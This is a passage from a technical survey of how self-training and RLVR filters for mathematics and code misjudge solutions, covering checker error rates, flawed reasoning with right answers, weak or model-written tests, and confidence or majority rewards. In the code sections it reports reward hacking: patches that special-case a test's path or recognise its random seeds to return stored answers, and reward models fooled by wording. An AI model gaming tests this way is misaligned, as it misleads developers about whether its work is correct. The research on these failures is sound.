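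GRPO still led by 7.7 points. It learned from failures, but it also drew new samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and saw more samples in total. Chaudhry did not separate these effects, so the remaining gap does not measure the effect of learning from failures alone. The check clearly mattered, because accuracy fell to 47.7% in a single run with the same GRPO settings but random rewards.

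## What a check of the final answer misses

The final-answer check in STaR, its successors and most RLVR systems for mathematics can misjudge an answer, usually by rejecting a correct one. It can also accept a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a solution, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it equals the gold answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 solutions to problems from four mathematics training sets and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each one as correct or wrong. The labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. On solutions by a strong reasoning model, three widely used checkers each had a precision above 99%, meaning that fewer than 1% of the solutions they accepted were wrong.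 But their recall, the share of correct solutions they accepted, averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on one of the harder sets. Gupta and Joshi, citing the same study, report average recall of 86% to 93% in mathematics and 35% to 58% on general science questions.

Many of the rejected solutions give the right answer in a different form. A checker may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. Recall was lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex problems that only those models can solve.

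A checker with high precision on one set of problems can still have a high leaked share on harder ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, a checker with 99% precision and 86% recall has a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. On problems the model solves only 5% of the time, a checker with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a leaked share of about 43%. Actual false-positive rates may well be lower. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

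In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems. A common checker rejected 226,000 solutions that had a properly marked final answer. Two language models re-graded these and agreed that 38.5% were correct. A manual review of 200 of them found only one mistake. If nearly all of the million or so solutions had a properly marked answer, the checker's false-negative rate was about 10%, which is consistent with the recall figures above. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

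These rejections matter most on hard problems, where GRPO may have only one correct attempt to learn from. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt on 50% of problems, but re-grading reduced that to 35%. The model had solved the other 15% at least once, but learned nothing from them because all its attempts at each problem received the same reward. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting the false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Huang and colleagues found a similar gain, from 55.0% to 57.3%, when a small language model re-graded answers that the rules had rejected.

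### Checker settings and wrong answer keys

The error rate also depends on how engineers configure the checker. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, submitted 4,990 rewritten gold answers to four checkers. The rewrites, such as adding a full stop, can't change an answer's meaning, so any rejection was a false negative. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, counting only the forms each checker was meant to handle. The two lower-scoring checkers were configurations of the same library, yet they disagreed on about half of the rewrites. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

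These percentages don't predict error rates in training, because models don't produce all of these variants equally often. But they show that much of the problem is easy to fix. They also show that accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare, since papers rarely report the checker's settings.

Xin also found a false positive that an average false-positive rate would hide. One checker accepted any number within 0.01% of the gold answer, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the gold answer was 10,000 or more, but none when it was smaller. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the gold answer was 10,000. Repeated filtering doesn't remove a false positive like this because it is concentrated in one kind of output.

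Even a perfect comparison with the reference answer fails if that answer is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Gupta and Joshi cite other cases, including errors in 11% of the reference solutions in the programming test HumanEval and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems.

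The harm from a wrong gold answer depends on whether the model tends to make the same mistake. If the answer key for the apple problem lists 5, the filter passes the same solutions as it did with the majority label, and J is again −0.8. If the key lists 17, no solution passes, and the problem has no effect on fine-tuning or GRPO. Misprints in an external key don't come from the model, so they should match the model's most common wrong answer less often than a majority label does. An ambiguous question can still mislead both the person who wrote the key and the model.

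### Right answers by guessing

Suppose a model reasons soundly on 400 of 1,000 questions and answers them all correctly. On the other 600, it picks an answer at random and writes a justification for it. The share of unsound solutions that pass the filter depends on the number of possible answers.

| Possible answers | Sound solutions kept | Lucky guesses kept | Unsound share of kept solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
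| 2 | 400 | 300 | 43% |
| 5 | 400 | 120 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.6 | 0.15% |

The filter makes no mistake about the answers in this example. Its only errors are at the level of reasoning.

Guesses are often better than random. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple methods, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30% accuracy on the five-option questions of CommonsenseQA. With guesses that good, the unsound share in the example would rise from 23% to 31%.

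STaR's output also included such solutions. In some, the model wrote that the answer must have the property in the question, then asserted without explanation that one option had it. In others, it made related statements that didn't support the answer, or treated a general question as if it were about one particular person.

A small human evaluation suggests that STaR nonetheless improved the explanations. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both with few-shot prompting and after STaR. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation higher.

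Higher sampling temperatures produced more solutions that reached the correct answer through bad reasoning. The harm was clearest in addition, where the model's written working became meaningless and its progress stalled. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out bad reasoning on questions whose answers are easy to guess.

### Training only on certified reasoning

Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, addressed this problem with PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require chaining together stated rules. Their tool, LogicGuide, works in three steps:

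1. The model translates the assumptions and the question into formal notation.
2. Whenever the model wants to draw a conclusion, a theorem prover lists every conclusion that follows in one step from what is already established.
3. The model can write only a conclusion from that list, and then restates it in ordinary language.

Poesia and colleagues ran two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B, an open model, using 200 problems. Training on all solutions with the right answer brought no meaningful improvement without LogicGuide, but with it, accuracy on new problems rose from 72% to 80% after one round. In some of these solutions, the model still guessed the answer after a few valid steps. When training used only solutions whose answer the theorem prover had certified, accuracy reached 86%.

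The comparison between 80% and 86% is the most informative because the model used the same tool in both cases and only the filter differed. The gain over ordinary STaR also includes the tool's effect on how the model writes its solutions.

The certificate covers the inferences but not the model's translation of the problem into formal language. If the model leaves out a "not" when it formalises a rule, it can derive a wrong conclusion by valid steps. This was rare in tests, where models formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6% of guided solutions. Translation errors more often left the model unable to reach any conclusion, which loses a training example but doesn't add a wrong one.

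Training on solutions with correct answers but uncertified reasoning can still help. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger model, on 120 of its correct solutions to logic problems. They then tested it on ReClor, a set of reading and logic questions from standardised exams. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.3% after training on ordinary solutions and to 65% after training on solutions written with LogicGuide. The model didn't use LogicGuide during the test, so some of what it learned carried over to problems that are hard to formalise.

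### Flawed reasoning on problems that are hard to guess

A model may produce a correct answer that it can't derive, even when there are a thousand possible answers and random guessing would almost never work. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small model after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, and found six kinds of flawed reasoning among its correct answers. For example, the model divided by x without checking that x wasn't zero, tested a rule on a few cases and treated it as general, or assumed that a triangle was equilateral when that happened to be the relevant case. In what the paper calls a Miracle Step, an invalid derivation suddenly arrives at the correct result.

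To find out how it could do this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning. On four mathematics benchmarks, the right answer was among its 64 most probable candidates for 33% to 73% of the problems. This was true of 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. The model could therefore often reach the answer without the derivation. Mang and colleagues think memorised answers from the original training text probably contributed, but the experiment doesn't show where the answers came from.

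Recent leading models also produce right answers with flawed reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. Mang and colleagues tested 2025 models and found flawed reasoning in 14% of right answers by GPT-5, 30% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42% by Claude Sonnet 4 and 48% by o4-mini. But they used only 32 questions, chosen because every right answer by their small model had flawed reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems.

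The rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement, even a harmless one, but not a missing proof by itself. The human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, but counted a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step.

Even with a fixed definition, the labels are uncertain. In the physics study, labels from physicists and labels from a debate between language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. The 16% rate is therefore an estimate based on difficult judgements.

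### Whether RLVR still favours sound reasoning

An answer check might improve reasoning even though it can't detect flaws, since sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem about GRPO. Let s be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. For large groups, the average advantages are

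sound solutions: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

unsound solutions: −s(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound solutions have a positive average advantage and unsound ones a negative average, so training should make sound reasoning more common.

In the five-option example, s is 0.4, α is 1 and β is 0.2. The average advantage is about +0.96 for a sound solution and −0.64 for an unsound one. A lucky guess receives the same +0.96 as a sound solution. The average for unsound solutions is negative only because four in five guesses fail and receive −1.04.

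The theorem treats all unsound solutions as one group, even though some pass the filter more often than others. Suppose that 40% of solutions are sound, 50% are random guesses among five options, and 10% recall the right answer and attach an invalid derivation. Then β is one third, so the condition holds. The table shows the rounded shares if the model exactly reproduces the mix of solutions the filter accepted in each round.

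| Round | Sound | Recalled answer, invalid derivation | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| 3 | 79% | 20% | 1% |

The share of sound reasoning doubles, as expected from the theorem, but so does the share of recalled answers. By the third round, nearly all the remaining unsound solutions have the right answer, and β has risen to 0.97, although Wen and colleagues expect it to fall during training. It rises in this example because the filter removes guesses with wrong answers but keeps flawed solutions with right ones. Further rounds with the same answer check would leave about a fifth of the solutions unsound.

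In the same way, a model that trains on a lucky guess may remember the answer when it sees the same question again, so it would no longer have an 80% chance of failing.

Wen and colleagues also tested their claim on real models. They introduced CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They used a language model to judge the reasoning of the open model Qwen2.5-32B and of a version trained with RLVR. The trained version scored higher at every K up to 1,024. In a separate training run, the improvement began early.

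This is good evidence that RLVR can increase sound reasoning, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's reliability by hand. Still, the language models that re-graded responses for Rao and colleagues found far fewer errors than the human experts did. If the judge missed more errors in the trained model's solutions than in the original model's, the measured improvement would be too large.

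The flawed solutions that Mang and colleagues found are consistent with this result. Wen and colleagues measured how reasoning changed during RLVR, while Mang and colleagues examined the flaws a model still had afterwards. RLVR can make sound reasoning more common and still reinforce unsound solutions that regularly reach the right answer.

### What checking each step adds

A step-level check can reject a right answer because of how the model reached it. In the five-option example, a check that rejected half of the lucky solutions and none of the sound ones would reduce the unsound share of accepted solutions from 23% to 13%. The advantage over a final-answer check is greater for recalled answers, since a final-answer check accepts all of them.

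The benefit depends on which errors the check can detect. RFT's check of each calculation is precise and takes little compute, but it would accept the apple solution that reaches 4 by computing 3 + 1, because the sum is correct and the mistake is in the choice of numbers. LogicGuide can certify every inference, but only for problems that the model can translate into formal logic.

For ordinary mathematical writing, researchers use a trained model to score the reasoning. Mang and colleagues wrote a rubric for each problem and rewarded solutions according to how well they met it. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% with answer-only rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards. Miracle Steps, in which a solution jumps to the correct answer without a valid derivation, became 71% less common.

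But a reward for reasoning can also reward writing that only looks sound. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used GRPO to train a model against a process reward model, which scores individual steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain had depended on wording. In another study, training on such a score reduced a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. Reliable data for training these scorers is also hard to get. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of step-by-step judgements. In the physics study, when the physicists and the language models both marked an error, they chose the same first wrong step only 51% of the time.

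Giving a step checker the correct answer may not help it find flawed reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. With it, the models detected 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They detected 8 points fewer of the flawed solutions that ended in the right answer, though this difference could be due to chance.

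In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the models the wrong answer from a faulty solution and told them it was correct. The share of these solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. They had relied heavily on whether the solution's conclusion matched the answer they were given. A step-level filter that sees the true answer may therefore mostly repeat the answer check. Hiding the true answer from the step checker and using it in a separate filter avoids this particular problem.

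## Filtering code with weak or model-written tests

When a model writes a program, the filter can run it. Each test consists of an input and an expected output, and the filter accepts the program if its output matches on every test. Differences in wording don't matter, and a lucky guess rarely passes because the program must be right on several inputs. But a program that passes may still fail on other inputs, and the expected outputs may be wrong.

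### What passing a test suite establishes

If a wrong program fails on a share f of all inputs and the test inputs are drawn independently, it passes n tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes three tests 86% of the time and 100 tests 0.6% of the time. Catching rarer errors takes far more tests, since a program that fails on one input in 1,000 still passes 100 tests about 90% of the time.

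Assuming that inputs are independent tends to overstate how many errors tests catch, because people tend to test typical cases. Suppose a program for the apple problem takes three numbers (apples at the start, apples bought and apples given away) but ignores the third. It passes any number of tests in which nobody gives an apple away.

The expected outputs become the main concern when a model writes both the program and the tests. Let q be the probability that the test writer shares the program's misunderstanding, so that the tests expect exactly the wrong outputs the program gives. The chance that the wrong program passes is then

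q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

| Tests | q = 0 | q = 10% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 11% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 30% |

More tests can't push the leak below q. They can also do harm, because tests that share the misunderstanding reject correct programs. If the tests are otherwise right, Youden's index, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs, is

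J = (1 − 2q)(1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

When q is above one half, J is negative, and adding tests makes it more negative. This J is an average over many problems. On any one problem, a large suite has a J close to 1 if its author understood the task and close to −1 if its author shared the mistake. A model with a low average q can therefore still train itself toward the wrong program on the problems it misreads.

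### Weak tests that people wrote

Even when q is close to zero, a suite can be too small to catch many wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs. On HumanEval, the larger suite exposed many wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that the larger suite had 80 times as many tests and lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%.

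Those figures concern evaluation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment on what weak tests do in training. Its main comparison was preregistered, with the tasks, the number of runs and the criterion for a harmful effect fixed in advance. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 MBPP tasks. In one condition, a program earned its reward by passing the original MBPP tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from EvalPlus instead, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps in each condition. Both sets of models were then graded with the extra EvalPlus tests on new tasks.

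Before training, 15.30% of the sampled programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This is a leaked share by the study's definition, although Gupta and Joshi's wording suggests a false-positive rate. During training, the model passed the extra tests about half the time. At that accuracy, a leaked share of 15% corresponds to a false-positive rate of roughly 18%, if the original tests rejected few correct programs.

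Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on new tasks was 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence limit for that loss was 0.75 points, within the study's preset margin of 1.5 points. Under both conditions, training raised accuracy on new MBPP tasks by 2.3 to 2.9 points. The higher reward therefore reflected more lenient grading, with no measurable difference in what the model had learned.

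An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests found that many had no real bug. In those cases, the test was wrong, its input fell outside the task description, or the program used a different output convention or ran out of time. As the auditor added rules for such cases, the share of programs with a confirmed bug fell from 69% to 48%. The stricter suite therefore wrongly failed some programs, which may be one reason switching to it gained so little.

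### Why the leak did not grow

False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. The study repeated the experiment with two other small models and later trained both for 800 steps. It again found no increase in the share of false positives, though for one model the analysis would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

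When some programs in a group fail the tests, GRPO gives all the programs that pass the same positive advantage, whether they are correct or wrong. Wrong programs get all of the positive advantage only if no correct program passes, which happened in about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed.

The wrong programs also shared no simple trick that training could have reinforced. For the most frequent recurring error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search found no programs written to fool the tests. The untrained models already made the same errors, and for 9 of 11 recurring errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among leaked programs before training as during it.

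But in two of the three models the leak didn't fade either. It would have faded if false positives were spread evenly over wrong programs, but they were concentrated in 77 of the 250 training tasks. On those tasks, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. On the worst tasks, where every program that passed before training was a false positive, only 15% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct program, so training rarely had one to reinforce.

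Sampling 16 programs per task before training can largely predict where this will happen. The ranking of tasks by leaked share in these samples correlated at 0.80 with the ranking during training. A developer could therefore repair the weakest test suites first.

These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short, self-contained tasks. A stronger model or a longer run might find a trick that works on many tasks. The effect on new tasks with weak tests is also unclear. The Qwen model improved 1.6 points less on these tasks when trained with the original tests, but one of the other models showed a difference in the opposite direction.

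### Hidden tests in software projects

Coding agents, models that read and edit files over many steps, train on larger tasks. The agent receives an issue (a written description of a bug or requested feature) and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The reward depends on tests from the original project, which the agent can't see. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks. They used two families of language models to look for errors and counted an error only if running code reproduced it.

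Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong, and the audit was inconclusive for another 37.3%. Tests also rejected correct fixes in 55% of about 2,000 tasks, often because they required something the issue didn't mention. In one task, the fix had to add a warning whose text the issue didn't specify, but the hidden test accepted only the project's exact sentence. All eight patches in one group of attempts added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the project's sentence, while four others failed only because of their wording. The update therefore rewarded matching the project's wording, which was unrelated to the quality of the fix.

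Flawed tests were most common among tasks that the untrained model never solved, affecting 74% of them compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Developers often drop unsolved tasks as too hard, but this removes few of the errors that affect training. Flawed tasks that the model never solved supplied only 0.9% of the groups of attempts that produced an update, because nearly all attempts at them earned the same zero reward. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5%.

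Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on different versions of the data. The model scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two sets of new tasks when trained on the audited tasks instead of the originals. This comparison mainly measures the effect of removing tests that reject correct fixes. They also added tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives. Training reward on the affected tasks fell by about 13 points, but scores on new tasks didn't change detectably.

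The reward fell because the grading was stricter. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from the model that had trained without them, that model's reward fell by about the same amount. This matches the MBPP result at a larger scale, but it doesn't show that false positives are harmless. The benchmarks for new tasks also accept some incorrect patches, so they can't show whether a model writes fewer incorrect patches.

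This kind of leak also affects fine-tuning data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches in public training sets that had been included because they passed their tests. He ran each patch and the reference fix on new inputs, then had language models review the cases where the two behaved differently. The models judged a few per cent of the patches wrong. Many more differed from the reference in harmless ways, such as output order, so a mismatch alone is a poor measure of error.

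Rajan's rate is well below the 26% in SWE-Gym, but the two are hard to compare because they come from different models and tasks, and the studies define a wrong patch differently. Zhang and colleagues also count only distinct patches, so repeated copies of the same correct fix count once.

Some of the patches Rajan found were tailored to the tests. One handled the exact path in the test as a special case, and another recognised the test's random seeds and returned stored answers. Nothing of this kind turned up in the MBPP experiment. Unlike an accidental bug, such patches could teach a fine-tuned model a way of passing tests that also works on other tasks. However, language models produced all of Rajan's labels, and no person checked the cases in the training data.

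### Letting the model write the tests

Writing good tests takes skilled work, so researchers have tried to have the model do it. In *CodeT* (2022), the same model writes the programs and the tests, and the method selects a program by their agreement. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) sets out the procedure in three stages:

1. The model reads the problem and writes tests, each with an input and an expected output. The 2026 comparison allows up to 500 per problem on HumanEval.
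2. The system runs every candidate program on every test and records which tests it passes.
3. Programs with identical records form a group. Each group's score combines the tests it passes with the number of programs in it, and the final program comes from the top group.

Suppose the model writes ten tests and eight programs for the apple problem, with the programs in the same proportions as the eight solutions earlier. Two tests involve no gift, so every program passes them. In one case, six of the other eight tests expect the correct output and two expect the output that ignores the gift, while in the other case the split is three and five. Each group's score in the table is the number of programs in the group times the number of tests they pass.

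| Group | Programs | Score if most tests are right | Score if most tests leave out the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Leaves out the gift | 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 7 = 28 |
| Adds the gift | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

In the first case, the tests can overturn a wrong majority because working out one expected output is often easier than writing a program that handles every input. In the second case, the tests and programs share a mistake, and their agreement raises the wrong group's score. *CodeT* reports large gains in pass@1 on several benchmarks, so the tests must often have added useful information. But CodeT uses the score only to select a final program. A self-improvement loop that used it to filter training data would let in each shared mistake.

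Later methods try to improve the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) generates several versions of each test, checks whether they converge, and discards tests that fail an agreement check against model-written programs. *DuET* (2026) predicts the expected output for a given input by running a model-written program, having the model trace through pseudocode, and taking a weighted vote. Running code prevents calculation errors, but neither method has a reference solution, so if most samples misread the problem in the same way, the resulting test can still be wrong.

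### How often generated tests are wrong

Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches in real software projects. Around 60% of the tests with a clear result failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected a correct patch. The causes included wrong import paths and assertions that reversed the documented behaviour. As a second check, a language model judged whether each test would block its target patch. Among the cases that could be checked by running the code, only about half of its positive judgments were right.

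Rajan also cites a study in which only 9% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected wrong ones. These tests had to work inside large existing projects, so the error rates probably overstate the problem for short functions like those in MBPP. Even so, a developer can't assume that a generated test is correct just because it runs.

What the developer compares the tests with decides which errors remain:

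| Anchor | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Execution alone | Programs that crash and tests that can't run | A mistake that the program and the test share |
| Agreement among samples | Errors that few samples make | A misreading that most samples share |
| A reference solution | Tests that reject the reference | Untested inputs, errors in the reference, and demands the task never stated |
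| A known wrong program | Tests too weak to reject it | Other wrong programs |
| A few human-written tests | Programs that fail those cases | Errors that those cases don't expose |

A reference solution is a strong check on generated tests because a test that the reference fails can be rejected even if every model-written program passes it. But this check doesn't make the test suite thorough. Zhang and colleagues kept a generated test only if the reference and every patch they hadn't labelled a false positive passed it, yet the resulting tests missed three quarters of the false positives.

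Anchors matter even more if the coder and the test writer train together, because each then supplies labels for the other. A test writer rewarded whenever current programs pass could write trivial tests, such as apple problems with no gift, while one rewarded for rejecting programs could write impossible expected outputs. A useful reward requires a test to accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. J would be a natural measure of this, but computing it requires knowing which programs are correct.

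If the majority of programs decides instead, a test that expects 5 in the apple problem looks perfect, and training the coder on it strengthens the mistake just as the majority label does. More programs then agree with the test writer's mistake, so q, the chance of a shared misunderstanding, would rise each round. A reference solution or a single human-written test that includes a gift would expose the mistake. The same risk applies if the model also writes the problems. A model that can edit its tests can pass them without a shared misunderstanding.

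### Rewarding confidence instead of running tests

A filter can also skip execution and reward programs the model is confident about. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared four such internal signals with GRPO rewarded by tests. They left out majority labels because programs that behave identically can look quite different, which makes votes hard to count without running the programs.

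One of the signals is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote:

r = (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ)

where T is the number of tokens and p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t. The other three measure how strongly the model favours a few possible next tokens. None depends on whether the program works.

Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 competition programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems.

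| Reward | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |

With tests as the reward, accuracy was 15.4% at step 100 and showed no such decline. The early differences are too small to rank the methods, since one percentage point is about three of the 279 problems. The later gap is clearer. When the models could write longer outputs, accuracy at step 80 was 17.9% with tests and at most 14.7% with confidence rewards. The run with tests was shorter than the confidence runs, so its accuracy at step 200 is unknown.

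Under self-certainty, outputs shrank from about 7,350 tokens to fewer than 650, and much of the model's reasoning disappeared. The other signals also produced very short outputs in some settings, and outputs that reached the length limit in others. Confidence rose for correct and wrong programs alike, so it became less useful for identifying which programs worked. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model slowed the decline under self-certainty but didn't stop it. Models with 4 and 7 billion parameters also produced less varied outputs, though the pattern differed between signals.

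The weak MBPP suite accepted wrong programs at a steady rate while the number of correct programs kept rising. The confidence rewards became a worse filter during training. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and Jin and colleagues trained with extensive test suites, so neither study directly compares weak tests with confidence rewards.

Confidence could briefly substitute for tests. When Jin and colleagues switched to tests after 50 steps of self-certainty training, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% it reached with tests from the start. When they switched after 105 steps, it reached only 12.0% in the 40 further steps they ran. For two of the other signals, the late switch lowered the score by less than half a point.

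## Filtering by the model's own confidence or agreement

Internal signals don't require an answer key or a test suite, so developers can use them on any problem the model can attempt. Some reward agreement among the model's samples, while others reward confidence in a single output. Both are based on the assumption that answers the model gives often, or with high probability, tend to be right.

### Rewarding agreement

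The majority reward for an output y is

r(y) = 1 if the final answer of y is the majority label, and 0 otherwise

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, a 2022 paper by Jiaxin Huang and colleagues, used this rule as a filter, fine-tuning the model only on solutions that reached the majority label. Later methods used the rule in reinforcement learning, with a new vote after every model update.

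*TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions of a benchmark without showing it the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and their most common answer becomes the label. The model is then trained on 32 of the 64 solutions with GRPO. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
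|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The gains depended on what the model could already do. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest. Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024.

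In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the same reward and tested it on competitions it hadn't trained on. With two of their three training sets, the model's best accuracy matched that of a model trained on gold answers. With the third, it reached about 75% of the gold-trained model's final accuracy, then fell as training continued. They point out that the reward is highest when the model gives the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is right.

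A vote also discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the majority reward for treating every answer except the winner alike. A method called EMPO uses a softer reward, giving each output the share of samples that agree with it. In the apple problem, solutions ending in 5 would earn 0.5, those ending in 4 would earn 0.375, and the one ending in 6 would earn 0.125. GRPO would turn these into advantages of about +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. The correct solutions are penalised less than under the majority reward, which gave them an advantage of −1, but training still favours the wrong answer.

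### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards score one output at a time. Let pₜ be the model's probability distribution over the next token at position t, yₜ the token it wrote there, and T the length of the output.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) |
| Sequence probability | Π pₜ(yₜ) |

Self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution is from U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. For a vocabulary of V tokens it equals

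KL(U ‖ p) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v)

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Entropy enters the reward with a minus sign, so a narrower spread gives a higher reward.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If each has a probability of 25%, the entropy is 1.39 and the self-certainty is zero. If one token has 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17 and the self-certainty rises to 2.08. Neither score changes if a different token has the 97%, so neither depends on whether the favoured token leads to a correct answer.

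In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) introduced Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. They report that it matched GRPO with gold answers on mathematics benchmarks and generalised better to other tasks such as writing code. Jin and colleagues trained directly on programming problems and saw only a brief gain from self-certainty before accuracy fell. The results are compatible, because good transfer from one kind of problem doesn't mean that a long training run on another will be stable.

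*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses token entropy as its reward. *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) uses sequence probability, partly to avoid generating the 64 solutions per question that TTRL needs for its vote. Sequence probability favours short outputs because it multiplies one probability per token. If every token has a probability of 90%, an output of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores about 0.00003. Jin and colleagues tested a reward that removes this effect by averaging the log-probabilities.

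Voting and sequence probability can also favour different answers. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer through 40 different solutions, each with a probability of 1%, and a wrong answer through a single solution with a probability of 10%. A majority vote over many samples would probably choose the correct answer, which has a total probability of 40%. Sequence probability would give the highest reward to the wrong solution.

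### Why these rewards sharpen what the model already prefers

He and colleagues derive the rich-get-richer effect of the majority reward from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. Training tries to raise the average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started the round with. If π₀ is the starting model, π the new one, and β the strength of the penalty, training maximises

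Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

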